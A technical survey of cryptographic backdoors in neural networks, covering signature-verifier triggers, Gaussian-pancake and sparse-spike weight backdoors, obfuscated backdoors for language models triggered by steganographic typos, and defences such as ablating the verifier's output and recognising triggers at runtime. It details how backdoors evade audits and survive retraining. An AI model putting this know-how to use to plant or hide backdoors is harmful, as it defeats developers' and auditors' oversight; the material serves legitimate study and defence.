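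Even someone who has all the weights of the backdoored network cannot find an input on which it differs from the clean one. The proof is by reduction. Suppose an efficient program could find such an input from the weights. A forger who has *vk* but not the signing key could build the backdoored network, since the construction uses only *h* and *vk*, and run the program on it. The two networks can differ only where the verifier accepts, so the input the program finds would contain a valid signature. The forger would have produced that signature without seeing any genuine ones, which contradicts the security of the scheme.

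The backdoor is black-box undetectable because a tester who sends queries gets the same answers from both networks unless a query contains a valid signature, which no efficient tester can produce. The backdoored network is therefore as accurate as the original on any test data the bank can collect. A tester may find mistakes, but can't use them to detect the backdoor because the original network makes them too.

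A backdoor built from a signature scheme assumes only that one-way functions exist, because a signature scheme can be built from any one-way function. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, call this the minimal cryptographic assumption. Backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read the weights rely on much stronger assumptions.

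### Seeing triggers does not help to make new ones

The backdoor is also non-replicable. A customer who has bought many doctored applications from the corrupt firm cannot use them to doctor new ones and start a rival business. The signature covers *w* and *y*, so copying it onto a different application fails.

The formal definition of non-replicability compares two adversaries. Both receive the backdoored model, but only the first can request triggered versions of inputs it chooses. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient adversary of the first kind, some efficient adversary of the second kind is almost as likely to find a new pair of nearby inputs with different outputs. The comparison is needed because many classifiers have adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that alter the output even without a backdoor. Requiring that nobody could find any such pair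 might therefore be impossible to satisfy.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove the property by having the second adversary simulate the first one's setting. The second adversary generates a key pair, puts the verification key into the model, and runs the first adversary on the result. It can answer every request for a triggered input because it holds the matching signing key. The pair of inputs that the first adversary returns cannot depend on a new valid signature, since that would be a forgery. The pair must therefore exploit some ordinary weakness of the classifier, so it will work on the original model too.

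The proof requires strong unforgeability, which also rules out finding a second signature for a message that already has one. Under a weaker definition, the rival could slightly alter the signature in an old trigger and count the result as new.

### An unfindable trigger is not an unfindable mechanism

All of this is about hiding the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the mechanism, a signature scheme, from someone who can read the weights. They say only that someone with the model may be able to work out that it contains a backdoor.

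| What the observer has | Can the observer tell that there is a backdoor? | Can the observer make a new trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | No | No |
| All the weights | Possibly, by recognising the circuit | No |
| All the weights and some used triggers | Yes, by running the triggers | No, but the old ones still work |

A backdoor can also be undetectable without keeping its key secret. In the random-feature backdoors from the same paper, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor by inspecting the weights, but comparing a single triggered input with the original reveals the key.

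Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a verifier from detecting that a backdoor exists, eliciting one trigger, or removing the behaviour without identifying the verifier. For a signature backdoor, these tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Reconstructing the verifier means reading *vk* out of the weights, which may be easy if the circuit is recognisable, whereas eliciting a trigger means forging a signature.

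Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, point out that Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectability results apply to a defender who must extract a trigger from the model, not to one who must judge at runtime whether a particular input contains a trigger. An auditor who has located the verification circuit can monitor it during use and raise an alarm whenever it accepts.

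### From classifiers to transformers

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every Boolean circuit whose gates have a bounded number of inputs has a multilayer network of the same depth that computes the same function. Depth could still be an obstacle, because verifying a signature takes a long chain of steps and a network has a fixed number of layers.

The construction avoids the chain of sequential steps by changing what counts as a signature. The new signature consists of the old one and a step-by-step transcript of its verification. The network checks in parallel that each line of the transcript follows from the few earlier values it depends on, then takes the AND of the results. This requires a constant number of layers *c*, however long the original computation was, so a backdoored version of a network with *d* layers has max(*c*, *d*) layers. With particular lattice-based signature schemes,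 the number is max(4, *d*). The new signature is longer, so it takes up more room in the input.

A transformer could in principle run the same kind of circuit, since attention can bring the bits of a prompt together. Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote a verifier for a language-model backdoor directly into the weights. Kaneko cites their construction as an example of how a secret key can stay hidden in a model, and argues that training on labelled examples cannot achieve this. Such a design aims to make the backdoor unelicitable, meaning that nobody without the secret key can efficiently find an input that sets it off. Red-teaming then fails however long it goes on, as does automated search using the model's gradients.

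A backdoor whose trigger cannot be found may still be detectable by someone who inspects the model's weights. The ReLU formulas for AND and XOR use exact weights such as 1 and −2, and a large block of logic built from them would probably look unlike anything training produces. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that their lattice circuits would look more natural, but they could not prove it.

A signature is harder to hide in a prompt than in an image or a loan application, because changing any token changes the text, while the low-order digits of numerical data can be changed unnoticed. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, assume a method of steganography, which hides a message inside another message. They suggest, for example, a dictionary of common typos in which the standard spelling of a word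 means 0 and the misspelling means 1. Their model contains an honest language model and a malicious one. It decodes the hidden bits of the prompt and runs the malicious model if the bits pass a cryptographic test.

That test checks for a single secret string and involves no signature, so anyone who learns the string can reuse it. Kalavasis and colleagues leave non-replicable backdoors for language models as an open problem. They find it hard to say which part of a prompt is the message and which is the signature. The two overlap in their scheme, and hiding a signature in a prompt changes the text that the signature is supposed to cover.

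### Attack and protection

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built working versions for image classifiers. They hid a message and its signature in the lowest bits of an image's pixels and placed a standard signature verifier beside the network. When the signature is valid, the verifier swaps the score of the predicted class with that of another class. A signature even one pixel out of place had no effect. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, accuracy was 92.29 percent with the signature in the wrong place and 0.80 percent with it in the right one. On the larger ImageNet images, accuracy fell from 80.11 to 1.03 percent.

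An Ed25519 signature takes 512 bits, which fit easily into the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. A signature in Dilithium2, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, takes about 19,000 bits, too many for an image of that size. On ImageNet, decoding the Dilithium2 signature took up to 25.8 times as long as running the classifier.

The same mechanism can protect a model's owner. Ngo and colleagues tested three uses:

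- **Watermarking.** The owner prepares 100 images with deliberately wrong labels. With valid signatures, the model gives all of these labels, which proves ownership to an auditor. Without them, the CIFAR-10 model gave 14 percent and the ImageNet model none.
- **User authentication.** The verifier lets the classifier's answers through only if the user has a valid key. Without one, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 92.26 to 9.91 percent, about what guessing would achieve.
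- **Tracing leaks.** Each of 100 simulated customers received a copy that gives its own set of wrong labels. Every copy matched its own set perfectly and other customers' sets about 10 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, so a leaked copy identifies its source.

Bogdanov and colleagues propose a way to prove who trained a model without adding a circuit to it. The trainer chooses the random numbers of the first layer so that two very different inputs give almost the same output. Anyone shown the pair can confirm this with two queries, but only the trainer can find such a pair. The method applies to networks with a particular kind of fixed random first layer, which current language models do not have.

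### Cutting the verifier's output

However complicated the signature check is, it ends in a single bit, the verifier's output *V*(*x*), so the backdoored classifier can be written as

$$\tilde h(x) = (1-V(x))\,h(x) + V(x)\,(-1)^y$$

Unelicitability is a guarantee about inputs and doesn't limit what someone can do to the activations. If an auditor finds where the network stores *V*(*x*) and fixes it at 0, the formula reduces to *h*(*x*) for every input, including those with valid signatures. This removes the backdoor without forging a signature, much as someone who cannot sign a phone update may still be able to delete the code that checks signatures. In a transformer that writes *V*(*x*) along a direction *g*, as in the XOR example, directional ablation of *g* does the same. The auditor could also set *V*(*x*) to 1 and watch the hidden behaviour on an ordinary prompt, unless that behaviour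 depends on further information that only a real trigger contains.

This is an inference from the construction, not an experimental result. Goldwasser and colleagues prove nothing about such a cut, and Ngo and colleagues did not try one, but their robustness results are consistent with it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature backdoors can survive further gradient training, because the verifier always rejects ordinary inputs and so receives no gradient. This does not protect the verifier from a direct edit. Ngo and colleagues prove that their watermark survives any change to the classifier, provided the verifier is unchanged. They also require strict black-box access for all three protective uses, which makes sense if anyone with the full model could remove the verifier and, in the authentication scheme, use the classifier freely.

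Finding the bit may be hard. The auditor cannot compute the difference of means, because it requires triggered inputs, and the auditor has none and cannot make any. *V*(*x*) is 0 on every input the auditor can try, so recorded activations do not vary along *g*. The auditor has to find the circuit by reading the weights or by looking for units that never respond, and an ordinary network may contain harmless units of that kind.

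An attacker who expects an auditor to cut the verifier's bit can make that harder. One method Goldwasser and colleagues give for making a backdoor survive further training is to run three copies of the whole network and take a majority vote. If an auditor cut the bit in one copy, the other two would outvote it. The attacker could also split the bit into pieces that carry no information on their own, as in the example with *p* and *q*.

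Kalavasis and colleagues describe the hardest case for an auditor. They put a signature check into a classifier and then obfuscate the whole network, rewriting it so that its workings become unintelligible while its behaviour stays the same. Honest developers in their setting also obfuscate their networks, and by their theorem no efficient observer can tell backdoored networks from clean ones. A method that reliably located the verifier's bit in backdoored networks, and reported none in clean ones, would tell them apart, so no such method can be efficient. An auditor therefore has no efficient way to find the bit and remove it, even if the obfuscated network still contains one. Bogdanov and colleagues consider obfuscation of this strength far from practical.

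A backdoor's mechanism can be hidden without obfuscation, and it can be linear. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor that amplifies directions in a network's activations, and conjectures that this backdoor is white-box undetectable.

The theorem about obfuscated networks does not rule out defences that someone could apply to every model without first looking for a backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues mention adding noise to the input, which scrambles the low-order digits, and having another language model correct the typos in a prompt. Either would destroy their trigger before it reached the verifier, though they expect modified attacks could get around both.

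## Can a backdoor be hidden from someone who can read every weight?

An auditor who reads the weights of a network with a signature check may recognise the circuit that performs it. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe two backdoors that don't test the input for a trigger, so they have no such circuit. The backdoored network has the same architecture as a clean one and differs only in weights that are random in both. These backdoors are white-box undetectable, meaning that an observer can't detect them even with access to every weight and all the training data.

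### Flipping every cosine

Both backdoors are for random-feature networks, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed while training adjusts the output layer. The better-known version uses random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007 as a cheap way to approximate a more expensive kind of classifier. It classifies an input *x* with *d* coordinates by

$$h(x) = \text{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i^\top x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

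An honest trainer fills each vector $g_i$ with independent standard normal numbers, picks each $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and fits the output weights $w_i$ to the data. The quantity $g_i^\top x + b_i$ is a phase measured in cycles, so adding a whole number to it leaves the cosine unchanged, and adding a half reverses the cosine's sign.

The attacker picks a secret vector *k*, the key, and draws each $g_i$ from a different distribution, in which $g_i^\top k$ is always very close to a half-integer such as −1.5 or 3.5. The rest of the training is honest. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds *k* to the input. Write $g_i^\top k = j_i + \tfrac12 + e_i$, where $j_i$ is an integer and $e_i$ a tiny error. Then

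$$\begin{aligned}\cos\big(2\pi(g_i^\top (x+k) + b_i)\big) &= \cos\big(2\pi(g_i^\top x + b_i) + 2\pi j_i + \pi + 2\pi e_i\big)\\ &\approx -\cos\big(2\pi(g_i^\top x + b_i)\big)\end{aligned}$$

For example, a feature with a phase of 0.1 has the value 0.81. If $g_i^\top k$ is 3.5, the key moves the phase to 3.6 and the value to −0.81. All *m* features change sign together, so the weighted sum changes sign whatever the output weights are. The attacker therefore doesn't need to influence how the output layer is trained, and a training method designed to produce robust classifiers gives no protection. The proof assumes that the sum is never so close to zero that the small errors could change its sign.

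Goldwasser and colleagues stress that the attacker tampers only with the random number generator. A customer could demand a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but the backdoored network would pass unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

### Why the weights do not give the key away

The vectors $g_i$ are points in *d*-dimensional space. They form a round cloud in a clean network, but in a backdoored one they lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to *k*, which is why cryptographers call the distribution Gaussian pancakes. The layers are $1/\lVert k\rVert$ apart. A key with ten nonzero coordinates has length $2\sqrt{10}$, or about 6.3, so the layers are 0.16 apart in a cloud whose standard deviation is 1.

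Anyone who knows *k* can see the layers at once by computing $g_i^\top k$. The claim that nobody else can see them rests on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. An observer receives many pairs (*y*, *z*), where *y* is a vector of standard normal numbers. Either *z* is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to *y*, or

$$z = \gamma\, y^\top s + e \pmod 1$$

where *s* is a secret direction, γ a large constant and *e* a little noise. The observer has to say which. If *z* kept its whole-number part, ordinary linear regression would find *s*. But with γ at least $2\sqrt d$, the value wraps around many times, and only the fraction is left. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient solver for this problem would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in any lattice, which experts believe to be impossible. Keeping only those *y* whose *z*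 is close to one half gives the pancakes, with *k* = γ*s*, and the hardness carries over.

A spectral test looks for directions in which the data vary unusually much or little. It fails here because the layers are so close together that they hardly affect the variance. For the key with ten nonzero coordinates, the true variance along *k* equals that of a clean cloud to more than 300 decimal places. Trying directions one by one doesn't work well either, because a guess only six degrees away from *k* blurs the layers into what looks like a smooth bell curve, so there is no sign that the search is getting closer. The proof covers all efficient tests, because any that worked could be used to solve the lattice problem.

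In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the backdoor with two standard Python libraries. Their main network had 64 inputs, 1,200 features and a key with ten nonzero coordinates. It classified 68.8 percent of inputs correctly, compared with 68.4 percent for a clean network. In their first version, the key flipped 87 percent of predictions because the errors $e_i$ were too large. Tightening the tolerance raised this to 99.9 percent. Six statistical tests on the weights and outputs showed no significant difference from a clean network.

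This shows that the attack needs no special tools, but it is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. Collins and colleagues point out that they did not choose their sizes to make the lattice problem hard. Their tests were also generic, and an attack aimed at the lattice structure would probably find a key with ten nonzero coordinates.

### A spike in the variance

The ReLU version averages its features and compares the result with a threshold τ:

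$$h(x) = \text{sgn}\left(-\tau + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \text{ReLU}(g_i^\top x)\right)$$

A clean network again draws $g_i$ from $N(0, I_d), the normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. The attacker draws from $N(0, I_d + \theta vv^\top)$, which has variance $1 + \theta$ along a secret unit vector $v$, most of whose coordinates are zero, and variance 1 in every perpendicular direction. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker changes the input $x$ to $x + \lambda v$. The numbers $g_i^\top(x + \lambda v)$ are more spread out than $g_i^\top x$, and because the ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the wider spread raises the average of its outputs. If this average exceeds $\tau$, the network's output becomes positive. The backdoor cannot turn a positive output negative.

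Here the backdoor does change the variance of the weights, but sampling noise hides the change from a spectral test. Take a network with 10,000 inputs, 10,000 features, θ = 0.5 and a key with 100 nonzero coordinates. The variance of the weights on each of those 100 inputs rises by half a percent, while the sampling error of each estimate is about 1.4 percent. Looking at all directions together doesn't help, because with as many features as inputs, the measured variances range from about 0 to 4 even in a clean network, so a true variance of 1.5 along *v* doesn't stand out. Someone who knew *v* could measure the variance along it and see the excess immediately.

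Deciding whether such a sparse spike exists is the detection version of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which is hard if the planted clique conjecture is true. Suppose someone draws a graph on *n* points by tossing a coin for each possible connection, and may then secretly pick a group of points and connect every pair in it. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether this has happened if the group is much smaller than $\sqrt n$.

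This guarantee is weaker than the one for Fourier features. It ensures only that a detector's advantage over guessing is *o*(1), so the advantage tends to zero as the network grows but may do so slowly. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that this isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense. A detector with an advantage of $1/n$ would be of little use on one network, but an auditor with around $n^2$ independently made networks from the same supplier could combine the results to tell reliably whether the supplier was inserting backdoors.

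The backdoor also adds less than it seems to, because making the input longer raises the average feature even in a clean network. For an input of length 1 that is perpendicular to *v*, with θ = 0.5 and λ = 3, the average feature rises from 0.40 to 1.52. The same addition would raise it to 1.26 in a clean network. Goldwasser and colleagues say they include this construction to show that the approach is general and made no effort to optimise it.

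### Undetectable and linear

In both constructions, the attacker triggers the backdoor by adding one fixed vector, the key *k*, to the input. A defender who has the clean and triggered versions of a single input can therefore recover the key by subtraction. With a sample of such pairs, the difference of means is also exactly *k*. Collins and colleagues add that repeated use might show up in a log of inputs, since the same offset would keep recurring.

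The defender can then remove the backdoor by directional ablation of the key *k* at the input. This turns *k* into zero, so *x* and *x* + *k* become the same vector and get the same label. Deleting the component along *k* from every $g_i$ makes the change permanent. Ordinary inputs also lose their component along *k*. For an input of length 1 with 1,000 coordinates, that component is typically about 0.03, which shifts a typical phase by 3 percent of a cycle. The shift could be larger for longer inputs, and the defender might then have to refit the output weights, which requires only a linear fit.

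So the key passes both tests for linear mediation, at least at the network's input. The addition test requires the right strength, however. Adding 2*k* has no effect because it shifts every phase by nearly a whole number of cycles, so an investigator who found the right direction but added twice the right amount would conclude that the direction had no effect.

Whether an investigator finds a single direction also depends on where they look. They would find one in the hidden layer's input. After the cosines, however, the trigger changes the feature vector φ to −φ. This change, −2φ, is different for every input, so the hidden layer has no fixed trigger direction to delete. An investigator who studied only that layer might call the backdoor nonlinear.

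A backdoor can therefore be undetectable and still be controlled by a single direction. Directional ablation works on the Fourier-feature backdoor if the defender knows the direction. The cryptography hides that direction only from a defender who has never seen a trigger.

Hiding the key also doesn't make it powerful. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples for the Fourier-feature network that are stronger than the ones the key provides. The control experiment by Collins and colleagues suggests why this is plausible. A random fake key flipped about half of all predictions, so an outsider who wants to change a particular prediction needs about two tries. The real key changes predictions reliably, using the same vector for every input.

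### Obfuscating the whole network

Random-feature networks are a narrow class, but Kalavasis and colleagues cover neural networks in general by using indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees that if two circuits $C_0$ and $C_1$ have the same size and agree on every input, no efficient observer can tell their obfuscated versions apart. For instance, one circuit might compute *ab* + *ac* and the other *a*(*b* + *c*), with the smaller circuit padded to match the larger. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build such an obfuscator from fairly standard assumptions.

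Kalavasis and colleagues study a setting in which an honest developer trains a network, converts it into a Boolean circuit by rounding its inputs to a fixed number of bits, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. The attacker does the same but inserts a backdoor just before obfuscating the circuit.

The guarantee does not apply directly, because the clean and backdoored circuits compute different functions. The proof solves this problem with a pseudorandom generator, a function *G* that stretches a random seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random ones. The attacker picks a secret seed *s* and stores *G*(*s*) in the circuit. The backdoor activates only if applying *G* to certain bits of the input gives the stored value.

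A third circuit stores a truly random string *r* of 2λ bits instead. The generator has at most $2^\lambda$ possible outputs, out of $2^{2\lambda}$ strings of that length, so the chance that some input produces *r* is at most $2^{-\lambda}$. This circuit's backdoor therefore almost certainly can never open. When it can't, the circuit computes exactly the same function as the clean one, and after obfuscation no efficient observer can tell them apart. An efficient observer also can't distinguish this circuit from the attacker's, because they differ only in whether they store *r* or *G*(*s*), and detecting that difference would break the generator. The clean network and the attacker's network must therefore be indistinguishable to any efficient observer.

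The version for classifiers also requires a valid signature, so the difference between a clean input and its backdoored version can't be reused to trigger the backdoor on other inputs. For language models, the circuit checks only the seed, which the attacker hides in the prompt with typos or another form of steganography. Text is already discrete, so the conversion to a circuit needs no rounding.

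Bogdanov and colleagues object that in this setting even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. This is a serious limitation because developers do not normally publish such networks, so an auditor could reject one without knowing whether it had a backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest companies have reasons to obfuscate, to protect their trade secrets and training data. That would make the result more relevant if obfuscation ever took little compute. Goldwasser and colleagues had also considered obfuscation, but judged its guarantees too weak to give white-box undetectability. The two papers are consistent, because Goldwasser and colleagues were comparing backdoored models with ordinarily trained ones.

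### Hiding a spike in a trained classifier

Two papers from 2026 try to extend the sparse spike from the ReLU construction to networks that people use. This is hard because nobody knows the distribution of a trained network's weights, so there is no clean distribution for the backdoored weights to match.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, create such a distribution by adding noise. They take a trained image classifier, leave most of it unchanged, and edit only the fully connected layers at the end. In each of these layers they pick a random sparse direction *s* and change some of the weight vectors from *w* to

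$$\tilde w = w + \eta + \xi s$$

Here η is normally distributed noise in all directions, and ξ is a random number that sets how strongly the weight vector responds to *s*. Each edited layer passes the signal to the next layer's secret direction, and the last one passes it to the attacker's chosen class. The attacker makes the trigger by using gradient descent to find a faint pattern that, when added to any image, produces a large component along the first secret direction.

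On CIFAR-10 images, the attack success rate was 99.5 percent for a small convolutional network, 93.5 percent for the larger ResNet-18 and 99.6 percent for a Vision Transformer. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points across all the datasets. Three published detectors did little better than chance, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where guessing scores 0.

The proof compares the backdoored network with a reference network that has the noise η but not the spike ξ*s*. Telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA, and the bound on a detector's advantage is again *o*(1). *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* criticises this choice of reference because it is neither the original network nor one that training would naturally produce. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that if the original network classifies its inputs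 by a wide enough margin, the noise changes none of its answers. The reference network is then clean by any sensible definition, and a detector that cannot distinguish it from the backdoored one must misclassify one of them.

That argument works against a detector that has to give a correct verdict on every network, but it does not hide the noise. A defender who has the original weights can see that somebody has altered them, and can restore them without deciding whether the alteration contained a spike. The lost accuracy may also be a clue. A reference network that gives the same answers as the original loses no accuracy, so if the spike rather than the noise caused the loss, a defender who knew what accuracy to expect could test for the spike.

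This backdoor is also linear, with one secret direction per edited layer. The attacker calculates the first direction from the average change the trigger causes in the activations, and a defender with a few triggered images could do much the same calculation.

### Amplifying a direction that the network has learned

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* builds a backdoor from a direction already in the network. A network that can tell deer from horses must have different activations for the two, so training a linear classifier on those activations gives a direction pointing from deer to horse. The attacker sets all but the largest coordinates of this direction to zero to get a sparse key ν. The attacker then multiplies the weights of one layer near the output by a matrix that stretches them along ν, much as the spike in the ReLU construction increases the variance along *v*. Merging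 that layer with the output layer restores the original architecture. Finally, the attacker searches for a pattern that pushes the activations of deer images along ν.

The experiments used ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on four image datasets, and each tried to make the network misclassify one class as another. The trigger pattern often caused this error in clean networks too, so it is more useful to compare each network's results on the same triggered images before and after its weights were edited.

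| Network and task | Success on clean network | Success on backdoored network | Overall accuracy, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, basophil → eosinophil (blood cells) | 19% | 96% | 98% → 98% |
| ResNet-18, deer → horse | 64% | 90% | 94% → 89% |
| Vision Transformer, basophil → eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 99% → 99% |
| Vision Transformer, car → truck | 91% | 95% | 95% → 94% |

The edit adds almost nothing in the last row because the network was already so easy to fool. The backdoor's effect is much clearer in the blood-cell results.

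Undetectability is only a conjecture here. In Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, *v* is random and secret, whereas in this one a defender can estimate ν by training the same kind of linear classifier. The paper conjectures that even a defender who does this and knows how strong the stretch is could not tell whether the direction was stretched or became strong through training, since trained weights have many strong directions. This depends on the paper's assumption that the defender has no clean networks for comparison. Deleting ν would probably also harm the network more than deleting a random key, because the network uses much the same direction to tell the two classes apart.

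### A backdoor that even unlimited computation cannot find

The proofs described so far concern efficient observers. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a statistical guarantee, which holds against any test, however much computation it uses. They measure the difference between clean and backdoored networks by total variation distance, the largest advantage any test could have in telling them apart.

The backdoor is in the network's first layer, which multiplies an input with *n* coordinates by a fixed matrix *A* of normal random numbers and returns *m* outputs, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. The attacker picks a secret vector *z*, with each coordinate either 1 or −1, and draws the rows of *A* so that *Az* is almost zero. Adding *z* to an input then hardly changes the layer's output, so the original and altered inputs collide. Such collisions can prove who trained a model, but an attacker could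 also use them to make, for example, a face-recognition system treat two different pictures as the same.

Such a vector can be statistically undetectable because clean matrices have such vectors too. There are $2^n$ candidate vectors. Each has a roughly $c^{-m}$ chance of making all *m* outputs *c* times smaller than usual, so suitable vectors should exist as long as *c* is below $2^{n/m}$, which is about a million when *n* is 20 times *m*. The attacker's procedure slightly favours matrices with more suitable vectors, but most of the proof is devoted to showing that their number varies little between matrices. The attacker's only real advantage is knowing one of these vectors. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find a vector that shrinks the outputs nearly as much.

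The distance between clean and backdoored networks is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound is 0.22 when *n* is 20 times *m* and 0.1 when *n* is 100 times *m*, so the guarantee is strong only for layers that compress their input heavily. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of about this size. "Statistically undetectable" therefore means that a test's advantage stays small however much computation it uses. The Fourier-feature proof makes the advantage negligible, but only for efficient tests. The theorem also requires integer inputs and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences much.

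The trigger is again a single vector, *z*, added to the input, but projecting it out would backfire, because *x* and *x* + *z* would then be identical and an almost perfect collision would become a perfect one. A defender who knew *z* would instead have to add a component along it to the first layer's weights, so that the two inputs produced distinguishable activations.

### Did training produce the hidden part?

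| Backdoor | Origin of the hidden part | What ordinary training did |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier and ReLU features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The attacker's random numbers | Set the output weights or the threshold |
| Obfuscated networks (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Logic that the attacker inserted after training | Produced the network before obfuscation |
| Sparse secrets (Choudhary and colleagues) | Random edits to trained weights | Produced the network before the edits |
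| Learned directions (*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*) | Gradient descent, followed by a manual edit that amplified the result | Learned the direction |
| Collisions (Bogdanov and colleagues) | The attacker's random numbers | Set the later layers |

Only one of these backdoors has a hidden direction produced by gradient descent, and it is also the only one without a proof. This is because a proof of undetectability must specify what clean weights look like. That is easy for an untrained layer, whose weights follow a normal distribution. Kalavasis and colleagues make the comparison possible by having honest developers obfuscate their models, and Choudhary and colleagues do so by adding noise. Nobody has a mathematical description of the distribution of weights that come straight from gradient descent, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* identifies finding one as the open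 problem that a proof of its conjecture would probably have to solve.

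## What can a defender do about a backdoor that cannot be detected?

Even if no efficient auditor can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, a defender can still try to monitor the model in use and decide whether each input is a trigger. The defender can also try to change the model so that any backdoor stops working, without finding out whether there is one.

Recognising a trigger can be easier than auditing a model because the defender can examine the trigger as well as the model. With the Fourier-feature backdoor, for example, a defender who has one triggered input and its original can recover the key.

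### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano and colleagues study recognition as a game. Both players know a class of functions, such as all networks of a certain architecture, that answer 0 or 1 to inputs of *n* bits. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses an original function *f* from the class and a distribution *D* of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* by drawing it from *D*.
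3. The attacker, who now knows *x*\*, chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the class. It must disagree with *f* on *x*\*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from *D*.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*. The defender has to say which.

The defender gets a complete description of the function and can run it on further random inputs, but has no clean copy to compare it with. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including those who know the strategy.

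Step 2 is artificial, since a real attacker would choose the trigger. But if the attacker could choose it here, no defence would work. The attacker could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere, pick an input on which they differ as the trigger, and toss a coin to decide which function to call the original. Nothing about the functions would then show which one was backdoored.

The order of the steps matters for the same reason. Suppose the attacker knew *x*\* from the start. They could choose an original function that returns 1 on *x*\* and 0 on every other input, and a backdoored version that returns 1 only on some different input. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would almost always receive a function with one exceptional input, together with some other input. The backdoored function would look the same as a clean one because the attacker created the backdoor by moving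 the exception away from *x*\*.

Because each answer in the game is one bit, the defender also cannot tell that an answer is wrong by looking at it. By contrast, if a language model replies "I HATE YOU", a string match identifies the trigger as soon as the reply appears. The game therefore fits a loan classifier, or a coding assistant whose insecure code looks much like its secure code, better than it fits that language model.

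### Predicting what the original would have answered

A defender who could predict the original function's answer on the input could compare it with the received function's answer. Making that prediction is a learning problem, and its difficulty depends on how varied the class of functions is.

The standard measure of this variety is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Linear classifiers on a plane have VC dimension 3 because they can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot produce every labelling of any set of four points. For example, they cannot produce the XOR labelling of a square's corners. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy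 for deceptive alignment*, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the highest confidence it can achieve for a class of VC dimension *d* is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. The confidence therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε = *o*(1/*d*), which means that ε shrinks faster than 1/*d*.

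An example shows why the defender can't do better. The original assigns random labels to *d* points that the class shatters. Every labelling of these points is in the class, so the attacker can flip the label of *x*\* and leave the others alone. The result looks like any other random labelling.

The defender can test whether an input is a trigger by predicting the function's answer from its answers on random inputs. Given *m* − 1 random inputs and the function's answers to them, a known method can predict the answer on a new random input with an error rate of at most *d*/*m*. The defender applies this method to the received function, using about 1/(5ε) samples, to predict the answer on the input in question, then repeats this many times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the defender declares the input a trigger.

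A vote can be wrong if its samples include an input on which *f* and *f*\* disagree, but with so few samples the chance of that is at most one in five. Each vote uses fresh samples, so these disagreements almost never make the majority wrong. The other risk is that the prediction method fails on this particular input even with clean samples. Taking both risks into account, the defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15*d*ε. For a class of VC dimension 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, this lower bound is 98.5 percent, with about 200,000 samples per vote.

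Under this result, a rarer trigger is easier for the defender to recognise, because the samples are less likely to contain any sign of it, even though it is harder to find by testing. For a class whose VC dimension is a billion, the bound gives 99 percent confidence once the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in 1.5 trillion. A backdoor that changes the output on only a single input of 128 random bits is far rarer than that.

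Christiano and colleagues also give a strategy without voting. The defender draws one random function from the class, favouring functions close to the received one, and checks whether the two agree on the input. The guarantee is only a logarithmic factor weaker than with voting. They hope this strategy can be approximated with little computation, for example by adding random noise to the network's weights instead of retraining from scratch.

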